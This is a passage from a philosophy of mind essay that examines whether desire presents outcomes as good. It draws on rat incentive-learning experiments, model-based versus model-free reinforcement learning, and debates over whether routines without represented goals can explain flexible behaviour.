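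David Velleman complained that the agent in these theories is "a square" who never does anything without regarding it as desirable. The standard counterexample is Milton's Satan, who resolves to make evil his good. Anscombe had replied that even Satan is after something good, the liberty of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman answered that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan" who ultimately loves the good like everyone else. Tenenbaum defends Anscombe by observing that Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food or badly played music. If badness as such attracted him, these should attract him a little too, so he must see something good in moral evil in particular.

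That is a good point about Satan, but if a defender can always find some respect in which the agent saw some good, the thesis rules nothing out. Heyes and Dickinson had the same worry about explaining away every experiment that an animal fails. Raz avoids this problem by allowing exceptions. According to Orsi, Raz treats acting for the sake of badness as a degenerate case, which we can understand but which is not acting for a reason, and says that a person who smashes the dishes in a rage acts with "diminished intentionality". The thesis then applies only to typical adult human action.

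Some harmless actions also fit badly with the idea that agents believe what they do is good. Hawkins gives the example of Frances, a young badger in a children's book who likes her lunch to "come out even". If her sandwich takes twelve bites, she eats her pickle in twelve bites too, and finishes them together. She couldn't say what is worthwhile about this. Crediting her with a belief in its value would take the ritual much too seriously, and Velleman is right to object. But she differs from the man with the radios because the ritual appeals to her.

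Her little sister Gloria is a harder case. Gloria can barely talk and may have no concept of good, but she obviously wants things. Velleman argued that adults teach children concepts like "good" by training desires the children already have. If so, children must have desires before they have the concept, and an animal that never acquires the concept can have desires too.

### Desire as an appearance of value

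Dennis Stampe, Oddie and Tenenbaum all replace the belief that an outcome is good with something more like a perception of it as good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer even to people who have measured them. Similarly, an outcome can still look good to someone who knows that it isn't. On this view, the mother doesn't contradict herself, because drowning the baby appears good to her for a moment without her believing that it is.

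Weakness of will is a harder case, because the weak-willed person acts on the appearance that something is good, rather than merely having it. For example, a student might watch a whole season of a television series while believing that she ought to be studying. Tenenbaum compares her to someone who forms a belief on evidence they know to be discredited. People do this even though it is irrational, and the comparison explains why we think the student is irrational too.

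The analogy alone does not resolve Gloria's case. As Hawkins points out, philosophers generally think that seeing a chocolate bar in a lunchbox requires the same concepts as believing that one is there. If wanting the bar is like seeing it as good, Gloria still seems to need the concept of good. Defenders can respond in two ways.

One view is that the appearance of value doesn't require concepts. According to Orsi, Hawkins thinks infants have "evaluative impressions", by which she means experiences in which a response such as grabbing an object feels to the infant as if it makes sense.

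The other option, which Tenenbaum prefers, is to place goodness in the attitude of desiring rather than in the content of the desire. Someone who believes that it is raining doesn't need the additional thought "it is true that it is raining", because believing something is already taking it to be true. On this view, Gloria's desire is only about milk, and wanting milk is already a way of taking it to be good.

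The second way out may be too easy. If wanting something automatically counts as taking it to be good, we can say that Quinn's man takes it to be good that radios are on. The thesis would then be safe from counterexamples, but it would add nothing to the claim that he is motivated, and his case could no longer be used to support it. So the attitude needs some feature that distinguishes it from a bare disposition. Orsi explains that Tenenbaum, in a 2007 book, looks for this feature in the way a subject moves from provisional attitudes to settled ones. Smithies and Weiss would look for a feeling of attraction.

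The incentive learning experiments suggest another mark of seeing an outcome as good, which is that experience can correct the value an agent places on it. Applying this test requires neither language nor a decision about consciousness. The rats had learned to value a drink, and they valued it less after trying it when they weren't thirsty. Nothing in Quinn's description of his man can be corrected in this way. He would presumably go on switching on radios just as eagerly however dull they turned out to be, because he had no expectations of them.

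### Aiming at the good without seeing it

On a still weaker version, desire has the *function* of directing an animal to what is good, whether or not anything appears good to the animal. Tenenbaum describes a related Aristotelian view on which a cat hunts mice because that is the nature of cats, and hunting is good for it as a cat. Human beings, on this view, are moved by a self-conscious idea of their own good. Such views have roots older than the modern debate. Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, argues that for Aristotle and Aquinas the guise of the good was primarily a claim about metaphysics, and that recent philosophers have narrowed it to a claim about intention and moral action.

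Velleman would reject this version too. He thinks a belief aims at truth and fails if it is false, whereas a desire aims only at its own satisfaction. On his view, a desire for something worthless fully succeeds if the person gets it.

The evidence from rats counts against him to some extent. When a rat wants a drink and gets it, drinking it can lower the value the rat places on it. If desire aimed only at satisfaction, the rat would have nothing to correct, so something holds its desires to a further standard. This doesn't show that the standard is *goodness*, because the mechanism evolved by natural selection, which favours reproduction. The urge that drives a Pacific salmon upstream is working perfectly when the fish spawns and dies, and it would be odd to call this good for the salmon.

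The functional version also drops the "guise" from the thesis. Orsi says that advocates of the thesis normally agree that desiring something that is in fact good isn't enough if the agent pays no regard to its being good. Even simple behaviour can have a function. A frog's strike, for example, has the function of getting the frog fed. If that were enough for aiming at the good, the frog would aim at it as much as the shopper does. One could insist that only *desires* count, but then we would need to know what makes something a desire, which the thesis was meant to explain.

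### Which versions could a rat satisfy?

A rat satisfies the functional version but probably fails the version that requires beliefs about value. No experiment described so far suggests that rats have a concept of good, let alone that they could give the answer Anscombe demands.

Whether rats satisfy the perceptual version depends on what an appearance of value is. If it has to be a conscious feeling, the answer depends on what rats feel, which their lever pressing does not establish. If it only has to be a value that attaches to an outcome, responds to experience and guides the choice of means, then rats that have been through incentive learning satisfy the condition, although a rat's habitual pressing does not show that it does.

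Even so, the analogy with perception may only partly fit rats. People can notice that a stick looks bent without believing that it is. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, sees a large dog approaching and retreats. The cat finds the pigeon desirable and the dog threatening, and these reactions change what it does, but it never judges that the dog is a *reason* to retreat. A hungry child reaches for an apple, realises that it belongs to her friend and decides to leave it. The apple still looks delicious to her, but she has considered whether that is reason enough to take it. O'Brien is inclined to count both as intentional agents, with the child belonging to a more demanding subtype. Rats are presumably like the cat. One attraction can outweigh another in them, but there is no evidence that they ever find an outcome attractive and conclude that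 it isn't worth having.

### Making sense and being moved

Much of this dispute comes from equating being moved by a desire and a belief with being influenced by a reason that justifies the action. Velleman, in *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, blames Donald Davidson for this. Velleman thinks these are two separate processes, and that someone can act on a motive without responding to anything as a justification.

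People sometimes act on a motive without knowing why the action makes sense. Boswell discusses Dave, who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives of the sort Freud described. These are his motives, but he has no answer when asked why he knelt. Butterfill imagines Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why a kiss should console him, and has to work this out much as she would if someone else had done it. Once she has, she carries on kissing him, now partly because it seems reasonable to her, though an onlooker might notice no difference.

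Kieran Setiya describes a father who knows his reason for acting when he runs out of a burning house without warning his family. He can truthfully say that he is running because of the danger and that the danger does not justify leaving them. Tenenbaum replies that an observer can explain an action by citing a bad reason, but it doesn't follow that anyone can decide to act on a reason they themselves regard as bad, just as nobody can sincerely judge that it is raining while regarding this as false. A defender could also plausibly say that safety looked good to the father, whatever he thought of himself. But this defends the thesis as an account of how the action appeared to the agent, which was also the subject of Anscombe's question.

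The thesis is quite plausible as a claim about what makes an action intelligible to the person doing it. Someone who sees nothing good in what they are doing is like Quinn's man, and Hawkins says that acting on an urge like his feels "mechanical and alien". But the thesis looks false as a claim about what causes behaviour directed at an outcome. Quinn's man finds his own behaviour baffling, yet he still searches the house for radios, and if one is unplugged, he may well look for a socket.

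## How does representing an outcome and its value make behaviour flexible?

Quinn's man can look for another socket when a radio is unplugged, but he would presumably keep turning on radios even if they began to give him headaches. A rat that falls ill after eating a food and then works less for it has a kind of flexibility that the man lacks.

An action's consequences can change, and so can their value. According to Edward Tolman's theory, a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that this theory predicts the rat will adjust to both kinds of change. According to Thorndike's theory, neither change should affect the rat's behaviour until pressing has turned out badly a few times.

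### The argument from change

The case for representing both an outcome and its value goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent's surroundings change, and so do its needs. Food runs out in one place and appears in another, and a thirsty animal has less use for dry food than a hungry one.
2. A routine ties a response to a stimulus without storing what the response leads to. After a change, the response stays the same until new experience of making it weakens it.
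3. An agent can instead store what each action leads to and, separately, how good each outcome is. It can then revise either of these and keep the other.
4. If the agent uses both when it chooses, a revision immediately affects every action that leads to the outcome in question.
5. Such an agent can therefore adapt to new surroundings or new needs without relearning its actions one by one.

An agent that represents an outcome and its value can adapt when something changes, but only if it uses what it has stored, which an overtrained rat pressing a lever fails to do. The agent also has to find out about the change. Agents with other designs might adapt as well.

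Peter Railton has made versions of this argument for over a decade. Chai and Railton say that people and animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans because "wired-in" responses are inflexible, and add that such responses also discourage exploration. They describe expectation as a capacity that combines what an agent represents with its goals, but don't say explicitly that outcomes and values must be stored separately.

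Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) are more explicit in the earlier *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*. They say an animal has to know what it will find where, how likely it is to find it, what getting it will require and what there is to gain. They suggest that the animal stores conditionals of the form "in these circumstances, this behaviour has this outcome with this probability", and evaluates the outcomes. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) likewise treats causal and evaluative representations as things that experience can build.

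Some of their evidence comes from rats that Karl Lashley described in 1929. The rats had learned to turn left in a maze to get food, and brain surgery then left them physically unable to do so. At the junction they turned 270 degrees to the right instead, even if they had to roll or drag a paralysed limb. This is good evidence that they represented where the food was, but it is not evidence that they represented its value separately, because the food was worth the same to them throughout.

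Railton's 2017 essay on desire allows experience to correct both beliefs and desires. *On Desire 2018. Part 53* quotes its parallel account of belief, in which confidence in a representation produces an expectation, then grows or fades as experience meets or violates that expectation. A shopper's belief should change if the shop turns out to be shut, and their desire should change if the food turns out to be dull.

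### Seeds on the right, water on the left

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward, makes the contrast exact. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action and adjusts it whenever it takes that action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here *a* is an action, such as going right, and Q(a) is the stored estimate of the reward from that action. The reward *r* is how much the agent values the result of the action it has just taken, at the moment it gets that result. The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. The arrow means that the new estimate replaces the old one. If the reward equals the old estimate, the part in brackets is zero and the estimate stays the same.

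A *model-based* learner works out the value of each action when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a) V(o)

Here *o* is an outcome, such as getting seeds. P(o|a) is the probability that action *a* leads to that outcome, and V(o) is how much the outcome is worth to the agent now. The agent multiplies these two numbers for each possible outcome and adds up the results (Σ).

Suppose an animal in a maze always finds seeds if it goes right and water if it goes left. It values them as follows:

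| State of the animal | Value of seeds | Value of water |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 10 | 2 |
| Thirsty | 1 | 8 |

The animal trains while hungry, and the experimenter makes it try both sides until its estimates are accurate. Either kind of learner will then rate going right at 10 and going left at 2. If the animal always chooses the action with the higher rating, it will go right, so an observer could not tell which kind of learner it is.

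Then the animal becomes thirsty. The model-based learner uses the new values to calculate 1 for right and 8 for left, so it goes left on its first trip. The model-free learner still stores 10 for right and 2 for left, so it goes right and gets seeds that are now worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for right drops to 10 + 0.2(1 − 10) = 8.2, which is still above 2, so it goes right again. The estimate after *n* trips is 1 + 9 × 0.8ⁿ. It is 2.21 after nine trips and 1.97 after ten, so the model-free learner goes right ten times before it goes left for water.

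A higher learning rate would reduce the wasted trips to four at 0.5, or to one at 1. But a learner with such a high rate overreacts to luck when rewards vary between trips, and it still has to make the mistake once before it can correct it. The delay also grows with the number of actions. If twenty separate paths led to seeds and the animal had rated each at 10, then at the original learning rate it would have to take every path ten times, or 200 trips, before it tried the water. The model-based learner would lower its rating of all twenty paths by changing one number, the value of seeds.

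The example assumes that the thirsty animal already knows what water is worth to it. The rats in the incentive learning experiments had to learn this by tasting. A model-based learner in their position would also keep using the old value, but it could correct the mistake by tasting the drink anywhere, because it needs to experience the outcome, not perform the action that produces it.

### When the seeds and water change places

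Now suppose the animal is hungry again, with its original ratings of 10 and 2, and sees the experimenter swap the seeds and the water. A model-based learner can change its probabilities without changing its values. Going left is now worth 10 and going right is worth 2, so it goes left at once. A model-free learner cannot use what it saw, because its estimate for an action changes only when it takes that action and gets a reward.

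The model-free learner does worse here than it did when its needs changed. It goes right and finds water, which is worth 2 to a hungry animal, so after *n* trips its rating for right is 2 + 8 × 0.8ⁿ, which approaches 2 but never falls below it. Its rating for left is also 2, from when water was there, so an animal that always takes the best-rated action never finds the seeds. To find them, it has to try the lower-rated side now and then. A single trip left would raise that side's rating to 3.6, which is enough to make it go left again if it has already gone right eight times and found water.

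The model-based learner has much less of an advantage if it doesn't see the swap. Suppose it also learns its probabilities gradually, at a rate of 0.2. After one trip on which going right produced water, it gives seeds on the right a probability of 0.8 and water 0.2, so right is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The model-free estimate after the same trip is also 8.4. The two learners match on every later trip, and neither finds the seeds. To do better, the model-based learner would have to explore, or know something more general, such as that seeds and water are always on opposite sides. The argument therefore supports the claim of quick adaptation to changes in the surroundings only for an agent that can find out about them in some way other than acting and getting less than it expected.

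This trap weakens one of Seligman and colleagues' main pieces of evidence. In the experiments they describe, animals heard a tone and got a shock five seconds later unless they jumped over a barrier, which also turned off the tone. They soon jumped whenever they heard the tone. The behaviourist explanation was that the tone had become frightening and that jumping brought relief by stopping it. If so, they should have stopped jumping after hearing the tone many times without a shock, but they were still jumping hundreds of trials later. Seligman and colleagues conclude that the animals expected a shock if they stayed put. But a model-free learner would also keep jumping, because it would have stored a bad rating for staying put and would never stay put long enough to correct it. The result counts against the behaviourist explanation but doesn't show that the animals represented a future shock.

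An agent that stored outcomes without values could follow the seeds to the other side of the maze, but it would have no basis for looking for water instead. A switch that made water the goal in thirst and food the goal in hunger would be enough for this example, but it would not help an animal that was somewhat hungry and somewhat thirsty, or one that had to choose between likely water and unlikely seeds. Values on a common scale let the animal compare such options. If going right produced seeds only 10% of the time and otherwise nothing, it would be worth 1 to a hungry animal, which should choose the water, worth 2. At 30%, going right would be worth 3, and the animal should choose it over the water.

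### How a brain might choose between the two

Predicting outcomes takes more computation when they are many steps away. An animal that chooses among three actions at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences to consider. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan asked why a brain would have both kinds of control and how it could decide which to rely on.

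They modelled a rat that presses a lever to release a food pellet and then has to enter a food tray, called a magazine, to get it. With more than one step, the value of an action depends on what the agent can do next:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *s* is the current situation, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* will lead to a new situation *s′*. The sum covers all possible next situations, and the "max" picks the best action *a′* available in each. In a final situation, where no actions remain, the value is just the probability of reward. If getting the pellet has a value of 1, entering the magazine when a pellet is waiting is worth 1, and so is pressing the lever. If the pellet becomes worthless, the same calculation gives 0 for both actions, whereas a model-free system that has stored a value of 1 for pressing keeps using it.

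Daw and colleagues point out that the two methods are prone to different errors. The model-based method makes good use of limited experience, because each new piece of information immediately affects the value of every action that depends on it. But each step of the calculation can introduce errors, since no brain can follow every branch. Looking up a stored value avoids those errors, but the value itself may be inaccurate. A model-free learner updates its estimate for one situation from its estimate for the next, so new information about the pellet takes time to change the stored value of pressing the lever.

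They propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimate of an action's value is and uses the more certain estimate. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the value, not chance in the outcome. If an animal knows that an action is rewarded half the time, chance determines whether the next attempt is rewarded, but the action's value isn't uncertain.

In the simulations, the model-based system's estimates were more certain early in training. After many rewards, the model-free system took over lever pressing, but the model-based system kept control of entering the magazine, which is one step closer to the food. When the simulated rats had two actions that produced two different foods, they had less experience with each action, so the model-based system kept control of both lever pressing and magazine entry. This fits the results of overtraining real rats.

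Brain damage provides more direct evidence that there are two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for habits, remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats keep working for a food they no longer want. Each system can apparently control the behaviour when the other is impaired.

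The evidence that the brain compares uncertainties is weaker, and Daw and colleagues call it "limited". They set out to reproduce the general pattern of the rat experiments rather than the exact numbers, and the switch to habit in their simulations depends on their assumption about how much error each step of prediction adds.

In their account of incentive learning, Daw and colleagues suggest that when a rat's needs change, its model-based system may already have roughly the right value for a drink, and that tasting the drink only makes the system certain enough to take control. They therefore predict that rats with a disabled model-free system should not need to taste the drink first. Dickinson and Balleine, by contrast, hold that V(o) itself is out of date until the rat tastes the drink.

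People show a similar division in how they judge actions. Cushman (2013) applies this division to morality, distinguishing the value people attach directly to an action from the value they attach to its expected outcome. For instance, an actor may balk at pointing a stage pistol at a colleague's head even though the actor knows it can't fire.

### Between stored values and full prediction

Daw and colleagues modelled the two systems as strictly separate but called this a simplification. An agent can predict a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for anything later, as a chess player works out the next few moves and judges the resulting position by feel. They think this may happen when animals learn to work for a signal that has accompanied food. The animal would predict that the new action produces the signal, then rely on a stored value for the signal. Animals can learn a new response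 to obtain such a signal even after the food has lost its value, which suggests that the signal had acquired a value of its own.

Evidence from people soon made a strict separation harder to defend. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a two-stage gambling task. The first choice led to one set of options 70% of the time and to another set 30% of the time, and an option from either set could then win money. Suppose someone ends up at the unlikely set and wins. A purely model-free learner would repeat the first choice because it was followed by a win, whereas a purely model-based learner would switch because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning set. The participants' choices showed a mixture of the two. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated mainly with model-free learning, also showed a mixture.

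Animals can also use both habit and prediction in a single run through a maze. Seligman and colleagues describe recordings from rats at a fork. Before a rat moves, activity in its neural map of the maze spreads down one arm and then the other, and the pattern predicts which way the rat will go. If the maze has side passages that never contain food, the rats soon stop exploring these in their neural map and run straight past them. An animal may therefore rely on habit for the parts of a route where it has no decision to make.

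Another intermediate method stores predictions of future states. Peter Dayan described it in 1993 as the *successor representation*. Instead of predicting one step at a time, the agent stores how likely each action is to lead *eventually* to each outcome, given how it usually behaves afterwards. In a simplified form, its calculation is:

Q(a) = Σ M(o|a) V(o)

This has the same form as the model-based calculation, but M(o|a) is a single stored prediction of the final outcome, so the agent doesn't have to assemble it from separate steps.

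The difference shows up on longer routes. Suppose a north gate leads to a room with a passage to seeds, and a south gate leads to a room with a passage to water. An agent with a successor representation has stored that the north gate leads to seeds and the south gate to water, so it takes the south gate as soon as it becomes thirsty. Now suppose someone puts the agent directly in the north room, where it discovers that the passage now leads to water, and then in the south room, where the passage now leads to seeds. A full model-based learner can combine these discoveries with what it knows about the gates and take the north gate when it is next thirsty. The agent with the successor representation still has its old predictions for the gates, so it takes the south gate until it has made the whole journey again or replayed it internally.

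People lie somewhere between these two. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that volunteers revised their choices more readily after a change in the rewards than after a change in the route to them, though they responded to both.

An agent with a successor representation stores outcomes and their values separately, so it would pass a devaluation test without working through any sequence of steps. A rat that passes the test therefore need not have imagined pressing the lever, walking to the magazine and eating.

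### Are outcomes and values really separate?

So far, we have described the flexible agent as keeping separate records of what leads to what and of how good things are. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) challenge the assumption that an agent first describes the world and then evaluates it. They think a goal shapes both the description and the evaluation.

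Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher who held that people group things together because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants water may treat various objects as cups because any of them would do, whatever else they have in common. Similarly, a person who only wants to reach the park has no reason to distinguish between the routes that go there. If they also want coffee on the way, they need to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues call these categories *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Two distributions belong to the same telic state if the goal ranks them equally.

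This could be a problem for the seeds-and-water animal. If its hunger led it to divide trips into those that end in food and those that don't, it would have stored nothing about the water on the left. When it became thirsty, the value it gives water would change to 8 at once, but this wouldn't help because it wouldn't know where to find any.

A good deal of evidence suggests that goals affect how brains represent things. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots. Activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which task they were doing. In another study, people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and activity in parts of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose, not just what the object was. These studies show that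 a goal changes what a brain emphasises, but they don't show that the brain fails to store other information.

In the 1940s, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran experiments that closely resemble the seeds-and-water example, using rats in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. Rats that explored the maze while neither hungry nor thirsty evidently learned where both were, since those later made hungry tended to go to the food and those made thirsty to the water. But rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water when they were tested hungry.

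One explanation, from Amir and colleagues' theory, is that the thirsty rats had no reason to record where the food was. Another is that they knew where it was but went to the water out of habit. Their choices alone don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, having an outcome available during training doesn't guarantee that an animal can use it when its needs change.

Even if the goal shapes what an animal stores, something like the distinction between P(o|a) and V(o) remains. Amir and colleagues suggest that a world model consists of probability distributions over experiences and that a goal ranks them, so prediction and preference are still separate. They also assume that the agent's model of its environment is fixed, and set aside how the agent acquires or updates it. Their theory is therefore better at explaining how an agent decides which differences matter to it than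 at showing that the agent could do without a separate record of what leads to what.

The way people divide up the possibilities may also influence their values, rather than only reflecting them. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* argues that people base their values partly on these divisions. Someone who has never distinguished a quiet evening alone from an evening with nothing to do may not be able to want one and dread the other. If so, learning a new distinction can change what a person values even if no outcome has turned out better or worse than expected.

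An animal's flexibility also depends on what its values are attached to. According to Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, foraging animals build maps that let them associate expected rewards with distant places and compare the routes there. Such a map would help a hungry animal find a new way to the right-hand side of the maze. But if the map held only the number 10 for that side, with no record that the reward was seeds, the number would not change when the animal became thirsty, and the animal would take a shortcut to seeds when it needed water.

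## Could enough routines do the same work?

An animal that goes to seeds when hungry and to water when thirsty could manage with two rules, "go right when hungry" and "go left when thirsty". Neither rule refers to seeds or water. If the seeds and water sometimes change places, and a mark on the wall shows where they are today, four rules are enough.

We can keep adding rules like this. An animal can distinguish only so many situations and make only so many movements, so a large enough table could list what it does in each situation, including its bodily needs and, if necessary, what has happened to it recently. A second animal that followed the table would behave exactly like the first, although nothing in the table represents an outcome. Even a devaluation test can't rule out such a table in principle, because a rat might have the rule "after drinking sugar and falling ill, press the lever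 less".

This is logically correct, but it leaves open how big the table would have to be and how an animal would come to have it.

### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots that relied on routines. Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Representation* that they ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them in layers, each of which connected some sensors to some movements, and one layer could override another. No central part of the robot held a goal and planned how to reach it.

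*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's reply to critics who thought he opposed all representation. He allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals. This makes his robots a clearer example than the frog, because Brooks knew what he had put into them, while we have to infer what is inside a frog.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) explains the approach in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow but wily predators. The insect has a few activities, such as feeding, wandering, avoiding obstacles and running away, and each responds to something it can sense nearby. When an object looms ahead, the signal to stop overrides all the others. To an observer, the insect seems to choose between goals, but its wiring already determines which activity it performs, and it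 never predicts what any activity will achieve.

Kirsh thinks some human activities are similar. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle seldom has to plan ahead, because a piece that fits now won't cause trouble later. The piece and the gap contain all the information the person needs, and the skill is in knowing where to look.

### Where Kirsh thinks routines run out

Mistakes are harder to undo in most activities than in a jigsaw. Kirsh argues that such routines work only if the cues an agent can sense are enough for it to choose an action that does no irreversible harm later. Many human activities don't meet this condition, such as predicting what others will do, preparing for events we can't yet see, following recipes and making room for a new pot in a full refrigerator. To make tea for guests, someone has to work out how much water and how many cups they need, and how to fit everything on the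 tray. They can then pour and stir by routine.

Kirsh also has an objection about value, which is that a creature like the insect would follow what he calls the "refrigerator model of desire". It opens the refrigerator, and its strongest need at that moment determines what it takes. Once it has eaten, its hunger drops and thirst becomes its strongest need. But Kirsh would give up an unappetising breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. That choice depends on taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger, and he doubts that any simple ranking of needs could produce it. He concludes that an agent with many desires has to weigh them against each other, and that this requires representing what the desires are for.

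Someone could always add a rule about lunch vouchers to the table. Kirsh has a good answer to this in his discussion of failure. A radio repairer who has tried all the standard fixes will reason about what could be causing the fault. A robot could have the right fix for every fault built in, but only if its designer had already done that reasoning, using concepts that the robot lacks.

This answer is weaker for animals, because natural selection can produce a useful rule without anyone working out why it is useful. But selection can only produce rules for situations that an animal's ancestors met. Learning can add rules for new situations, though the animal usually makes some mistakes in the process.

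Kirsh also argues that we couldn't pick up unfamiliar objects by looking up the right grip. The grip depends on shape, hardness, smoothness and weight, so we would need a "table of enormous complexity". It is easier to estimate a few properties, such as the centre of mass, and work out the grip from those. This is a good reason to represent objects, but it doesn't give us a reason to represent goals as well.

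### Flexibility or efficiency?

If routines can do so much, why would animals evolve anything else? The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. Kim Sterelny developed this idea in a 2003 book, which *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises and criticises.

Sterelny starts with animals that respond to a single cue. A cockroach runs when hairs at the rear of its body detect a puff of air. Such a mechanism requires few resources, but other animals can exploit it. For example, some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Where single cues are misleading, selection can favour animals that combine several. To judge whether an egg in its nest is a cuckoo's, a reed warbler uses the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether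 a cuckoo has been nearby. Selection can also favour using the same information in different ways. An animal that has noticed a predator might flee, or it might carry on and keep watch. Sterelny thinks that a state that draws on many cues and is not tied to any one behaviour is starting to resemble a belief.

Sterelny thinks the same argument doesn't apply to the desires of most animals. Unlike predators and parasites, the parts of an animal's own body gain nothing by deceiving it, so signals such as thirst should be reliable. He questions what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of just on thirst. He thinks most animals can manage with drives in a fixed order of priority. Humans, and perhaps a few other species, benefit from representing and ranking what they want because their choice of actions is so wide and their needs are so changeable.

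Armin Schulz doubts that flexibility explains why either beliefs or desires evolved. He argues in *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) that an organism with only reflexes can be just as flexible. He thinks beliefs and desires evolved because they produce the same behaviour more efficiently.

In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz gives the example of an ape that has to decide which coalition to join. A purely reflexive ape would need one rule for an offer that five high-ranking apes make with a hand gesture, another for the same offer made with an eye movement, and more rules for offers from seven lower-ranking apes. An ape that can represent "attractive coalition" and "offer" needs only one rule, which is to accept offers from attractive coalitions. An ape that also represents goals doesn't need a table of rules at all, according to Schulz, because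 it can work out its response. But this takes time and attention, so he expects representation to evolve where good responses depend on many cues but are fairly easy to compute, and where the environment changes often.

In a reply to a reader, Schulz concedes that some decisions are hard to make by reflex. If A causes both B and C, an animal that represents this can produce B on its first attempt by acting on A, without trying C. He thinks a reflexive animal could imitate this if it learned quickly enough. But the imitation would not be perfect, because the reflexive animal would have to learn by trial and error what the other animal already knew.

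A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Schulz's 2018 book objects to how he measures efficiency. In one of his examples, representation reduces the number of behavioural dispositions an organism has to store and consider from 16 to 8. But a reflexive organism doesn't store or consider a table of its reflexes; the table is only our description of them. The reflexes do use energy, but it isn't clear how to compare this with the resources needed to store and manipulate representations.

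The review also points out that some flexible behaviour requires neither representations nor a long list of reflexes. A female cricket can find a chirping male wherever he is because the placement of her hearing organs creates differences in the sound that steer her towards him.

### Counting the rules

It still helps to count how many separate things an animal would have to get right, through evolution or learning. Suppose it can be in 100 situations, with 4 possible actions in each, and its actions can lead to 10 outcomes. It also has 20 motivational states, such as being thirsty, or being both hungry and cold.

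If the animal relies on routines, it needs a rule for each combination of situation and motivational state, or 100 × 20 = 2,000 rules. If it represents outcomes, it needs to know what each action leads to in each situation, which takes 100 × 4 = 400 links. It also needs to know what each outcome is worth in each motivational state, which takes 10 × 20 = 200 values, for a total of 600 entries.

| Motivational states | Rules in a table of routines | Links plus values |
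|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 400 + 40 = 440 |
| 5 | 500 | 400 + 50 = 450 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 400 + 200 = 600 |

Each additional motivational state requires 100 more rules but only 10 more values, so the number of entries an animal saves by using values depends on how varied its needs are. With five motivational states the saving is small, and with four the routines need fewer entries. This fits Sterelny's view that an animal with simple needs can rely on drives.

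The count favours the animal that represents outcomes, because it assumes that each action always has the same result in a given situation. If each action could lead to any of the 10 outcomes, the animal would need a probability for each one. It would then store 4,000 probabilities and 200 values, more than twice as many entries as the table of routines. It would also have to do a calculation every time it chose.

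Storage space is therefore a weak general argument for representing outcomes. The better argument is still that an animal with separate values can adapt by revising just one of them. If a food makes the animal ill, a table of routines doesn't show which rules lead to that food.

We could try to prepare the table for this by including a separate set of rules for every possible history of illness. Each of the 10 outcomes either has or hasn't made the animal ill, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. At 2,000 rules per history, the table would need 2,048,000 rules. If actions have fixed results, the animal that represents outcomes needs only 10 more entries, one for each outcome, for a total of 610.

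A table could reproduce a rat's response to devaluation, but a rat is very unlikely to have such a table. Nearly all its rules would cover histories that neither the rat nor its ancestors had experienced, so neither learning nor natural selection could have put them there. A smaller table that the rat revises by trial and error is much more plausible, but then the rat would have to make the mistakes that the devaluation test is designed to detect.

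### Values without goals

David Spurrett defends a position between a fixed order of drives and full desires. He thinks Sterelny overestimates how clear the body's signals are. Artificial sweeteners, for example, trigger sugar receptors. Cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about 8 to 1 on a person's nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine such signals before they are much use in deciding whether to look for somewhere warmer.

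Even a clear signal of a need doesn't show how to meet it. A cold animal might shiver, huddle with others or move to a warmer place. One option may use more energy while another takes more time or exposes the animal to predators. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that animals can handle such choices by representing what their options are worth on a common scale. He calls these representations preferences, and regards them as more modest than desires because they need not be conscious or take part in reasoning.

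A fixed order of priority is sometimes good enough. Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if a hormone released during egg-laying didn't suppress feeding. A slug doesn't have to represent its eggs as bad food. But as Spurrett points out, an animal with a strict order of priority will miss benefits it could have had. If water always came before food, for instance, the animal would abandon a large meal for a sip of water.

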